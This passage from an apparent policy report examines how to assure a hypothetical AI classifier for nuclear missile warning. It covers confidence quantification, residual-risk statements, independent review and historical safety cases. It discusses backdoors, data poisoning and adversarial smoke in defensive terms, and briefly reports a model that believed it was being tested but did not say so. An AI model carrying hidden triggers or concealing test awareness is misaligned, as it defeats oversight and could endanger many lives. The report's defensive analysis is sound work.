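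The developers would do better to limit the sensor claim to the three fuels and leave other kinds of smoke in the threat model. For those other kinds, the suppression argument would have to rely on other parts of the system, such as the older software and the crew's own view of the images. The developers would have to rewrite the argument to show this, and they would record the doubt in the statement of residual risk.

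### Keeping a record that others can check

A year later, the technician may have left and nobody may remember why the team chose those three fuels. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard form for this information. A shortened card for the smoke doubt could look like this:

| Part of the card | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Open, version 3 |
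| What | Smoke from untested materials may hide a launch from the classifier. |
| Why it matters | The sensor argument assumed that results from clear air would carry over to smoke. |
| Who | A trial technician raised it, and two infrared specialists and an attack tester investigated. |
| When | An opponent could use it at any time. The team will reopen it after any retraining or change of satellite. |
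| Where | Infrared images of launch sites where an opponent can light fires |
| How the team responded | It retrained on smoke from three fuels and found no misses in 600 trials. It has not tested other materials. |

One published card concerns a drone that combines data from three kinds of sensor to avoid other aircraft. The original argument relied on the assumption that combining them would make detection more reliable, but when the sensors were out of calibration, their errors reinforced each other. The card describes a partial remedy, which is to keep the camera from pointing too near the sun. It also records that some drones cannot use this remedy and that the risk of missing an aircraft remains. A reader learns much more from this than from a note that the problem has been "addressed".

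Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested the cards in a user study. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers make a case look strong by recording many trivial doubts and leaving out or misclassifying the serious ones. A neat card format cannot prevent this, but it would help to keep every dismissed doubt with the reason for its dismissal, and to include challengers who do not work for the developers.

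### Whether to put a number on confidence

An official who must accept the remaining risk will probably want the developers to state their confidence as a percentage. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recall disasters that support arguments both for and against such numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which a number might have prevented. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

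Most methods start with a judgement about each piece of evidence and calculate upwards to the top claim. Some use Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one claim depends on others. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates disbelief in a claim from ignorance about it. Diemert and Weber's method, Certus, uses nine verbal levels from "reject" to "certain". They estimate that a case with about 350 elements would take 13 hours with Certus, 14 with a Bayesian network and 26 with Dempster–Shafer theory. These figures assume an average of five minutes to judge each piece of evidence, which seems far too short for evidence from a backdoor search. But even ten times as much work would be manageable when assessing a nuclear warning system.

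A more serious problem is that the confidence figures may not mean anything. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods. Proponents usually supported their method with an example that gave a plausible answer, and seldom with a controlled experiment or historical study. When Graydon and Holloway changed the examples slightly, they got implausible answers.

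Some methods average the confidence in several claims, so many strong claims can hide a weak one. If the classifier's developers were 95 percent confident in four branches of the tree and 10 percent confident that the model contained no backdoor, the average would be 78 percent, even though an opponent with a backdoor could ignore the other four branches. Averages also depend on how the developers divide their claims. Two claims at 95 and 50 percent average 72.5 percent, but replacing the first with ten smaller claims at 95 percent each raises the average to 90.9 percent. In another method, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.01 percent, yet confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 90 to 86 percent.

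Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these results. They calculate confidence only after the argument has passed the logical check and the search for defeaters, so a case with a 10 percent claim would never reach that step. They multiply the result by the confidence that the list of claims is complete, so doubt about completeness lowers the result sharply. They consider the example with ten smaller claims contrived, because dividing one test campaign into ten should reduce confidence in each part. They also no longer recommend their earlier formulas for general use.

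The new method has different formulas for different relationships between claims. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate them with three supporting claims, in which someone has 90, 85 and 80 percent confidence:

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All three must hold, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | At least 55% |
| All three must hold, and they are independent | 61.2% |
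| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | 85% |
| Their coverage overlaps completely | 90% |
| Each covers the same concerns in an independent way | 99.7% |

The same three judgements can therefore leave 45 percent doubt or 0.3 percent, depending mainly on what the assessor assumes about independence. An opponent who finds a shared cause of failure can invalidate the most favourable assumption.

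The reply deals with most of the counterexamples by leaving the hardest work to the people who check the logic. It offers arguments and worked examples, but not the experiments that Graydon and Holloway wanted. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the numbers as a supplement, useful for comparing arguments and finding weak points.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes calculating belief, disbelief and uncertainty through a whole argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes revising confidence while a system is running. With such updates, years without an incident could raise the confidence figure for a warning model even if an opponent was waiting to manipulate it.

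High confidence is also difficult to reach when an argument has many necessary parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the older formulas to seven parts of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. Being 95 percent confident in the conclusion required 99.3 percent confidence in each part.

Numbers are more useful for judging one piece of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure from the statistician I. J. Good:

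log [*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)]

Here *P*(*E* | *C*) is the probability of seeing the evidence *E* if the claim *C* is true. Suppose a backdoor search finds 30 percent of the backdoors that testers plant and never raises a false alarm. A clean model always passes, and a model with a backdoor passes 70 percent of the time, so the ratio is 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, and passing is only weak evidence that the model is clean. If the search found 99 percent of the planted backdoors, the ratio would be 100, at least for backdoors like the planted ones. The developers should include ratios like these in the case, but they should not give an overall percentage in the statement to the official.

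### Why a risk table fits an attacker badly

Military engineers usually summarize risk with a table of severity against likelihood. The Pentagon's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, has four levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and likelihoods from improbable to frequent. Each combination has a risk level of high, serious, medium or low.

The severity scale does not go high enough for nuclear warning. A single accidental death already counts as catastrophic, so a nuclear war would fall in the same category as one death.

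Likelihood is the larger problem. No opponent is known to have deceived a launch classifier, so the developers could call an attack improbable. A catastrophic but improbable event is only a medium risk in the table, and a program manager can normally accept a medium risk. But if an opponent has a working attack and decides to use it, it will almost certainly succeed, and the same weakness becomes a high risk. The opponent's decision also depends on the political situation, so an attack that is very unlikely in a quiet year may become likely in a crisis, when a false warning would do the most harm.

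Under the standard, engineers assess software by the severity of the possible harm and how much control the software has, because they can rarely estimate how often it will fail. This approach suits the classifier better, but it ranks software that only informs people below software that acts alone, and this classifier could cause a disaster by giving people misleading information.

Assurance 2.0's own categories have a similar weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby divide residual risks into significant, minor, manageable and negligible, and suggest that ten minor risks might be acceptable when 100 would not be. Counting risks this way makes sense for accidents, whose probabilities add up, but an opponent needs to exploit only one of the ten and will choose the most useful.

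The developers could describe the risk in three other ways:

- **Attacker cost and access.** If six testers with a copy of the model found an attack in three months, a similar opponent needs no more than that. Testers can measure this directly. If they found nothing, however, they have no such figure to report.
- **Scenario coverage.** The case can list the combinations of missile, weather, satellite and attack that the testers tried. The gaps are the useful part. "We covered 96 percent of scenarios" sounds reassuring, but an opponent is free to choose from the other 4 percent.
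- **Worst credible consequence.** The developers assume that an attack has worked and follow its effects to the President. This requires no guess about the opponent's intentions, but people can still argue over which consequences are credible, so someone outside the project should decide.

A formula that Bloomfield and Rushby quote shows why the last of these matters. If *P* is the probability that the case is right, the total risk is *P* times the risk when it is right, plus (1 − *P*) times the risk when it is wrong. Suppose *P* is 95 percent, and the chance of disaster is one in a million if the case is right but one in 100 if it is wrong. The total risk is then about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong. These numbers are invented, and nobody could supply real ones for a hostile government, but the example shows why an official needs to know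 what would happen if the argument failed.

### A model statement and an evasive one

For suppression, the statement for the hypothetical classifier could read as follows, with all findings invented:

> We have not shown that release 1 can detect a launch through smoke from materials outside our trials, or that its model file contains no backdoor. An opponent with a copy of the model and several months to rehearse could probably find a smoke that hides a launch from the classifier. The crew would still have the older software and the unprocessed images. In drills where the classifier gave no alert, crews found 46 of 50 such launches, as many as crews who had never used it. Warning of a launch they missed would have to wait for radar, and where radar coverage is missing, there might be no warning before impact. The Commander of Strategic Command accepts this risk, with the agreement of the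 Commander of Space Command. Acceptance ends after 12 months, or immediately if the developers retrain the model, a satellite's detector changes, custody fails, or anyone demonstrates a new attack.

The developers could instead write this:

> Leading experts tested the model extensively and found no significant vulnerabilities. The residual risk is low and meets program requirements. Trained operators are always in the loop, and the program will keep monitoring emerging threats.

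The second version does not tell the official which attack might work or what the operators would have left to look at if it did, even if every sentence in it is true. It names no one as responsible for the risk, and "continue to monitor" never requires anyone to stop using the classifier. If the classifier later missed a launch, an investigator could not tell from this text whether the official had known about the weakness.

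The first version would help an opponent, so the program office would probably classify it. That justifies restricting who reads the statement, but not making it vague for the person who signs it. The office would also need a second statement for fabrication, where the harm is a false report in the minutes before radar can check it.

### Who can accept the risk

No public rule specifies who may accept the risk that a warning model will be deceived. Under the Pentagon's usual system-safety practice, a service's senior acquisition executive accepts high risks, an executive in charge of several programs accepts serious ones, and the program manager accepts the rest. A user representative must formally agree to high and serious risks.

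These executives are responsible for delivering equipment, so they have a reason to want the classifier in service. The commander responsible for the integrity of the warning system would be a better choice. That is currently the head of Strategic Command, although Space Command runs the sensors and should have to agree. NORAD's commander should probably see the statement too, because that officer validates warnings for both the United States and Canada.

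The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes spreading the work more widely. Several defence bodies and the National Nuclear Security Administration would write a common method for assessing AI risks. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it, including tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The chief AI office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the group of senior officials that oversees the US arsenal, bringing expertise that the council lacks. One named person should still sign, because members of a council can share responsibility so widely that none of them feels it.

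A surety deviation excuses a departure from a rule, while a residual risk is something the developers have not shown about the classifier. Smoke could still fool the classifier even if the office complied with every rule or obtained every deviation it needed. If the surety rules applied, the office would need both the deviations and the acceptance of risk, and the case should link each deviation to the doubts it leaves open.

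Under the surety rules, an operation without a second safety measure needs approval from the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security. A warning model that lacks a second measure against a known attack should likewise need approval from someone more senior than the official who accepts ordinary gaps.

### When to withdraw the case

| Event | Why the old evidence may no longer apply | Who should watch for it |
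|---|---|---|
| The developers retrain the model | Any of its parameters may have changed | The program office |
| A new or altered sensor enters service | Its images may differ from those in the training and tests | Space Command |
| Researchers publish a relevant attack | The testers may never have tried it | A named member of the attack team |
| Custody of the data, model file or signing keys fails | Somebody may have replaced a file or learned something the threat model assumes is secret | Security staff |
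| AI makes attackers markedly more capable | A search that was too expensive during testing may have become cheap | The attack team |

A weakness in a signature algorithm, the danger that the December 2026 cryptography announcements raised, would count as a failure of custody.

The last event needs a definition, because AI improves all the time and people will otherwise disagree about what "markedly" meant. Every three months, the attack team could give a current AI agent the classifier, a description of its defences and a fixed budget. If the agent found an attack that the human testers had missed, or repeated their best attack at a tenth of the cost, acceptance would end. The one-tenth threshold is arbitrary, but it is better to set one in advance than to argue about it during a crisis.

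An opponent might want the classifier withdrawn, and could try to prompt this just before launching a missile by publishing an attack or letting the Americans discover that it had stolen the model file. Commanders therefore need to decide beforehand whether an expired classifier is switched off, leaving the crew with the older software, or kept running for a few days with a warning on the screen. If they keep it running, the same official should have to sign again.

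A withdrawal plan also has to work in practice. Barrett and colleagues considered a claim that a dangerous AI function would be out of service within a week of becoming unsafe. This required detecting a new kind of attack within one day, updating the safety case within the next five and taking the system offline within one more. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Barrett and colleagues' confidence in these steps was 48, 81 and 56 percent. Each step depends on the one before it, so confidence in the whole plan was 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22 percent. Detection was the weakest step, and it could be weaker still for the classifier, because a thief can copy a model file without leaving a trace. The 12-month limit is meant to cover undetected events like this.

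## Independent review of the model and of the case

The official who accepts the residual risk of the hypothetical launch classifier relies on the developers' statement. The developers want the classifier in service, and under the threat model one of them may be working for an opponent, so other people have to examine both the classifier and its assurance case. The strictest published procedure of this kind is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), which the Department of the Air Force uses for the software that most directly affects a nuclear weapon.

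### The Air Force's cross-check

The Air Force has three levels of checking. After a small change near certified software, the developers can repeat the relevant tests themselves. For software that carries targeting data inside a missile or aircraft, an independent team does the checking but assumes that any faults are accidental. The NSCCA is for software that can create, change or validate a critical signal, such as a launch command. Its team also looks for deliberate faults and has to protect its own work from sabotage. A warning model falls outside these definitions, so its program office would have to adopt the NSCCA voluntarily.

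The reviewers must be managerially, financially and technically independent of the developers. The two groups cannot belong to the same company. If both are in government, their chains of command may meet only at the head of a major command or agency. The program office chooses the reviewers, but the nuclear branch of the Air Force Safety Center must approve the choice and receives a report on the reviewers' work at least once a year.

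The team then writes its own requirements and test procedures, which must be designed to find sabotage and unintended actions. The program office may show the team the developers' versions only after it has finished, so that the developers' assumptions do not influence its work. The team also assembles its own tools, taking from the developers only what it needs to duplicate their working environment and getting the rest from the original suppliers. This protects it against a developer who hands over an altered compiler.

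The developers are not supposed to learn how the team tests. Reviewers sign nondisclosure agreements, and even a report of a fault should leave out anything that reveals which procedure found it. For three years, or for the latest release cycle if that is longer, the developers also may not hire a former reviewer to work on the same program. This makes it harder to buy knowledge of the tests or to reward a lenient reviewer with a job. However, the rule does not stop a former developer from joining the reviewers and checking their own work.

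Reports of ordinary faults go to the program office. If a fault looks like sabotage, the team must report it directly to the safety branch, because the saboteur could be someone who handles the ordinary reports.

At the end, the team tests the production software on equipment equivalent to that used in operation. It also rebuilds the program from its source code and compares the result with the delivered copy bit for bit. If the developers later modify the software, the team has to examine the changed lines and every component that exchanges data with the software.

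### What carries over to a learned model

| Part of the NSCCA | How it would apply to the launch classifier |
|---|---|
| Independence | Unchanged, but it should also cover the suppliers of recordings and labels |
| Own requirements and tools | Applies, and the tools now include the simulator and the training software |
| Search for sabotage | Works for the ordinary code around the network, but only partly for the network's stored numbers |
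| Withheld test methods | More important than before, because developers can train the classifier on any test they learn about |
| Hiring bar | Unchanged, although it shrinks an already small pool of specialists |
| Direct reports of sabotage | Harder to apply, because a maliciously altered label looks like a careless one |
| Bit-for-bit check | Confirms which model is in service, but rebuilding it requires an exact repeat of the training |

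Reviewers may be unable to tell malice from carelessness, so they should send every unexplained weakness in the classifier to the safety branch, whether or not it looks deliberate.

The largest gap is in the search for planted rules. Reviewers who read the source code of a conventional program might find a line that ignores launches after a certain date, and they could ask who wrote it. In a network, training would spread such a rule over many stored numbers that no person wrote.

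### Retraining and secret tests

Independent retraining is the closest substitute for rebuilding a program from source, and an NSCCA team would already have the tools for it. Once the reviewers have trained a second classifier, they can use the attack testers' gradient methods to search for scenes on which the two classifiers' scores differ most, instead of waiting for a disagreement in service. If the developers' classifier gives a plume beside four fires a score of 0.1 and the reviewers' classifier gives it 0.9, the reviewers can tell that something needs explaining without understanding either network. Analysts would still have to sort out the harmless differences, and the comparison would not reveal any poison that both versions share.

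The reviewers can also keep a secret set of test scenes. The results are good evidence of how the classifier handles situations its developers did not prepare it for, but the set becomes less informative with use. Once the reviewers report a failure, the developers can train on that kind of scene, and the next version may pass the test but still fail on similar scenes, as in the example of smoke from untested materials.

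The Air Force's rule about withholding methods has limited value, because developers cannot repair a weakness they don't know about. As a compromise, the reviewers could prepare groups of ten related scenes. When the classifier fails on a group, the reviewers would disclose one scene and use the other nine to check whether the repair works more generally. However, a secret test set is unlikely to contain a trigger that only the opponent knows.

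### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to work out how the numbers inside a model produce its output. Its original aim was close to what an NSCCA team would need. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early paper that compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved away from that ambition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from reverse-engineering whole models to more practical problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, but this proved difficult, and it now focuses on work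 that can improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

Lindsey's statement is about language models, which are far larger than a launch classifier would need to be. A small network trained for one task might be easier to explain, although open sources contain no full explanation of a network that classifies launches.

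The best new tools may also not work on a launch classifier. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the original information, though the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. It also made AI agents better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and the agents could succeed without access to that model's training data. These results are encouraging for finding planted behaviour, but both copies start as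 the language model under study, and a launch classifier has no language ability to build on.

Some researchers are more optimistic about full explanation. testingthewaters discusses work by the company Goodfire, which argues that individual neurons, the small units inside a network, are easier to interpret than people had assumed. In one experiment, removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised a language model's average error by only 2.9 percent. That result is less reassuring to somebody looking for sabotage, because a backdoor that responds only to four fires in a square would hardly affect the average, so it could be in the activity that the researchers removed.

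Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that an AI system is misaligned, but says that failure to do so "tells us little". The same reasoning applies to a planted trigger. If reviewers find neurons that lower the score whenever four fires form a square, they can stage the scene, confirm the fault and reject the classifier. If they find nothing, they should give the result little weight, especially since a skilled trainer can hide some backdoors from every efficient search.

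### Reviewers of the whole system

The NSCCA covers software, while a separate body, the Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group, judges whether a whole weapon system meets the four surety standards. Under the *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), a military department convenes a group for each study and disbands it after accepting its report. Members need extensive experience with nuclear weapon systems and must have had no direct responsibility for designing, developing or producing the one under study. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Studies, Operational Safety Reviews and Safety Rules* (2023) lists representatives of the Department of Energy, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and several Air Force organizations among the permanent voting members, and the chair votes only to break a tie.

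The group's way of recording disagreement would be especially useful for a warning model. A finding needs a majority, but members who disagree can sign a minority opinion, which goes into the report in the same format as the findings. After the members have signed, nobody may change the report except to correct administrative errors. The military department may reach a different conclusion, but it must note the difference and give its reasons. The practice dates back to at least 1996, when the Department of Defense's *Safety Studies and Reviews* made the chair responsible for recording minority opinions. From such a report on the classifier, the deciding official would learn, for example, that two of seven reviewers distrusted the backdoor search, and an investigator could later read their reasons.

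The surety group has two shortcomings that a group for the classifier should avoid. First, technical experts attend as advisors without a vote and can submit findings only through a voting member. A machine-learning specialist would probably be one of these advisors, so the person who best understood a weakness might be unable to record a dissent. At least one such specialist should have a vote. Second, regular reviews can be five years apart, which is too long for a case that expires after 12 months, although any voting member can request a special study sooner.

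The group has no oversight powers. Its strongest category of recommendation is to restrict use of a weapon system until someone corrects the deficiency, but the group can also draft rules that let a system keep operating with a known vulnerability. This may be sensible for a deterrent that can't just be shut down. The argument for it is weaker for the classifier, because a crew can switch the classifier off and still use the older software.

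The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, would look at how the crew and the classifier perform together in realistic conditions. This test could reveal that tired crews ignore marks late in a night shift, which no examination of the network would show. However, good results in routine operation are weak evidence that the system can withstand deception, and reliability figures can mislead even without an opponent. Hayes (2026) argues in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* that Strategic Command's methods for estimating the reliability of its weapons and command procedures may give nuclear commanders false confidence.

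In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for all nuclear-armed countries to carry out new fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These broader reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic, and aim to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. She argues that earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, and that AI may undermine both assumptions.

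"Related systems" could include missile warning, which the weapons rules appear to leave out. A fail-safe review could therefore examine the whole path from the satellite to the President. Its terms would need to state that "inadvertent" use includes an order based on a fabricated warning, because such an order would be neither accidental nor unauthorized. Williams does not describe a procedure as detailed as the NSCCA, so a fail-safe review would complement that kind of examination but could not replace it.

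### The Nimrod safety case

Independent reviewers can still do their job badly. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The aircraft had a safety case, an assurance case about safety. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team produced it between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent advisor. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

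Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, but that the actual one "missed the key dangers". Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces his finding that 40 percent of the hazards were still "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so work on the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

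The ministry and QinetiQ should have caught this. Haddon-Cave found that the ministry's team did not read the manufacturer's reports carefully and never properly appointed a safety advisor to audit the case. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the ministry accepted the work with little challenge, and that neither it nor QinetiQ asked intelligent questions.

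QinetiQ and BAE Systems were separate companies, so a rule requiring corporate independence would not have been enough. A reviewer of the classifier's case should have to show what they checked, for example by repeating a sample of the attack tests and tracing several claims down to the raw data. Missile warning has operated for more than 60 years without starting a war, which could encourage reviewers to assume that it too is "safe anyway", but that record includes no known attempt to deceive a learned model.

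Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* summarizes his proposals to make them shorter and easier to understand, bring the work in-house, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody starts by assuming safety. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. Preparing the classifier's case in-house would help, because the organization that operates it would understand its weaknesses. It would also make outside review more important, because that organization would be judging its own equipment.

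### Confirmation bias and the evidence on results

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the safety case format itself encourages confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and interpret ambiguous results in the system's favour. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, because the value of safety work comes from finding hazards.

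Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 responds to this concern by making the search for defeaters part of the method. Another reply is that the bias isn't unique to assurance cases. A developer who fills in a checklist also wants to pass, and a checklist contains less reasoning for a reviewer to attack. Both replies have some force, but they depend on who attacks the argument. If the classifier's developers write their own defeaters, they will tend to think of the ones they can answer. Leveson's objection is therefore a strong reason to give the search to outsiders and judge them by the faults they find, but a weaker reason to do without a written argument.

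There is little direct evidence that assurance cases reduce accidents. Leveson complained in 2011 that careful evaluation was lacking. In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill examined seven claimed benefits by surveying more than 50 sources and interviewing nearly a dozen practitioners. They found support, but also counter-evidence and caveats. Comparing accident rates is difficult because serious accidents are rare and regulators often change other things when they start requiring safety cases. For a warning model, the comparison may be impossible because there is no public record of attacks on such models.

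Reviewers could at least measure their own performance. Suppose an outside group plants ten flaws in a copy of the classifier's case, such as an unsupported claim or a test result from the wrong release. The reviewers find seven of them, along with 14 genuine flaws. If genuine flaws are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 70 percent of them too. The case then contains about 14 / 0.7 = 20 genuine flaws, of which about six have not been found. The real number could be higher, because a flaw hidden by a saboteur would be harder to find than most planted ones. Even so, the official would learn much more from this estimate than from a statement that experts had reviewed the case.

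### Reviewing in secret

All of these reviews need people who understand machine learning and are allowed to see nuclear warning data. Williams observes that frontier AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI. The number of people who understand both and hold the necessary clearance is not public but is probably small.

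The need for independence makes the shortage worse. Suppose the classifier needs four groups of eight people: developers, attack testers, reviewers who retrain it, and challengers who look for defeaters in its case. That makes 32 specialists, none of whom should work in two groups. The hiring bar also keeps former reviewers out of development for at least three years. If the program office cannot find enough people, it will be tempted to let the attack testers review their own results, or to fill the review team with nuclear experts who have to trust what the developers tell them about the network.

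The office could reduce the shortage by opening some of the work to outside researchers. It could use the same network design and training software to build an unclassified stand-in, trained on public satellite images of wildfires and gas flares, and invite any researcher to attack it. Cleared reviewers could then try any successful attack on the real classifier. Opponents would learn from the stand-in too, but under the threat model they already have a complete copy of the real classifier. If nobody broke the stand-in, that would be only weak evidence that the real classifier can withstand attack, because its training data and weights are different.

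Outsiders still could not check the final judgement. After the Nimrod fire, Haddon-Cave could publish the safety case's failures and name the people responsible, and other engineers could learn from those failures. The evidence from a false missile warning, however, might stay classified for decades, and a reviewer who had missed an obvious weakness might go on to review the next model.

Reviewers who are overruled in a secret program cannot appeal to the public, so they need to be able to appeal to somebody with authority. In 1990 a panel advising Congress on nuclear weapons safety proposed red teams that could go directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy if they could not settle a safety dispute with a weapon's designers. Reviewers of the classifier should be able to appeal to the commander who accepts the risk, and then to cleared members of Congress, who could read the minority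 opinions themselves.

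## Where high-consequence fields have accepted evidence short of proof

Even excellent reviewers could not assure the official that the hypothetical launch classifier will withstand every attack in its threat model. Officials have approved other dangerous systems without that assurance, including nuclear warheads, the software that shuts down a reactor and the procedures for sending a launch order. Whether the official could approve the classifier on similar grounds depends on what evidence those officials had and whether anybody was trying to make their systems fail.

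### Warheads without explosive tests

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992. Until then, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, confidence in the weapons had relied heavily on the judgement of designers with long experience of successful tests. Training new designers had also depended on testing.

The weapons laboratories now have to show, without new nuclear tests, that each type of warhead is still safe and reliable. They use old test data, inspections of dismantled weapons, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and computer simulations. Every year the directors of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia send a written judgement to the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, who forward it to the President. The head of Strategic Command adds a separate assessment. Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear explosives, also review each other's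 warheads, so each has to satisfy a rival that has its own experts and simulations.

In 2001 the laboratories began developing a common method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. GAO reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration has endorsed it as the principal way to certify weapons without explosive tests. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* sets out the method on behalf of Livermore and Los Alamos. It was written by Goodwin and Juzaitis, who ran weapons work at the two laboratories.

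The method treats a nuclear explosion as a series of steps. At each step, some quantity must stay within a certain range for the next step to work. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, calls these ranges "gates". The margin *M* is the distance between the value engineers expect and the nearest edge of the gate, and *U* is the uncertainty in that distance. Engineers want *M*/*U* to be comfortably above 1.

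Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warhead's first stage must release at least 8 units of energy to set off the second, and that designers expect it to release 10. The margin, *M*, is 2. Measurements contribute an uncertainty of 0.6 and simulations another 0.8. If the two errors are independent, the total uncertainty, *U*, is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0, and *M*/*U* is 2. If both could err in the same direction, the cautious choice is to add them, which raises *U* to 1.4 and lowers *M*/*U* to about 1.4, even though the warhead and the data are the same.

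Somebody therefore has to judge how the errors are related before the ratio means anything. The ratio also isn't a probability of success, and *U* includes only errors that people have thought of. If the plutonium aged in a way that no simulation included and the energy fell by 2.5 units, the warhead would fail despite its ratio of 2.

Congress was concerned about the method and asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to examine it, including any significant differences between the three laboratories. The council supported wider use of the method but concluded that it could not certify a warhead alone and would always need surveillance of the stockpile, experiments, testing to failure and interpretation by experienced designers. The council also wanted stronger connections between simulations and experiments. An earlier review, which the council discusses, had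 raised concerns about how the laboratories were applying the method.

This calculation accounts for processes such as plutonium ageing, but not for an intelligent opponent searching for the edge of the gate. Hayes notes that Strategic Command's definition of weapon reliability explicitly excludes enemy action. Its planners account for enemy defences separately, as the probability that the weapon gets through. The Department of Energy's programme against subversion handles sabotage.

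The council also considered whether the laboratories could certify a new design without testing it. The National Academies point out that the United States used the Hiroshima bomb without having tested one. Its designers had much more confidence in its simple gun mechanism than in the complicated implosion design used at Nagasaki, which they first tested in New Mexico. The comparison is discouraging for a neural network, which is more like the implosion design.

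### The reactor software at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast, was the first in Britain to rely on software as its main means of shutting down the reactor in an emergency. In 1991 a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The inspectorate had published what it would require.

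According to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the plant's safety analysis required the software to fail on no more than one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor had to shut down. The limit was one in 10,000 for a second protection system, which used fixed wiring instead of software. If the two systems failed independently, both would fail on about one in ten million occasions.

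A figure that low is necessary because some faults are common. Welbourne explains in *Safety critical software in process control and nuclear power* that regulators typically want the total frequency of radioactive releases to be less than about once in a million years. If a fault such as a loss of feedwater can happen ten times a year, protection against it may fail at most once in ten million demands. But Welbourne adds that engineers cannot justify a claim better than about one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 for any single design, because a human error in the requirements or the manufacturing can disable every copy at once. Two different systems are therefore needed. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the software at Sizewell was designed to protect against all faults, and the wired system only against the more likely ones.

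In 1991 the inspectorate decided it could credit safety software with a failure rate no better than about one in 10,000, and only if the developers fully met a demanding list of requirements. Sizewell needed only about one in 1,000. The reactor's four protection channels ran identical copies of the software, so a fault in the program could affect all four.

The evidence included compliance with standards, a trace from each requirement to the design, tests of the complete system, and an independent assessment of the finished product. Littlewood and colleagues report that the buyer put about as much effort into its own assessment as the developer had put into checking the software, and used different techniques. They also calculate that statistical testing could have added support for a failure rate of one in 1,000, with 99 percent confidence, after about 4,600 simulated emergencies without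 a failure. At five minutes each, these would take 16 days. Supporting a rate of one in 10,000 would take 160 days.

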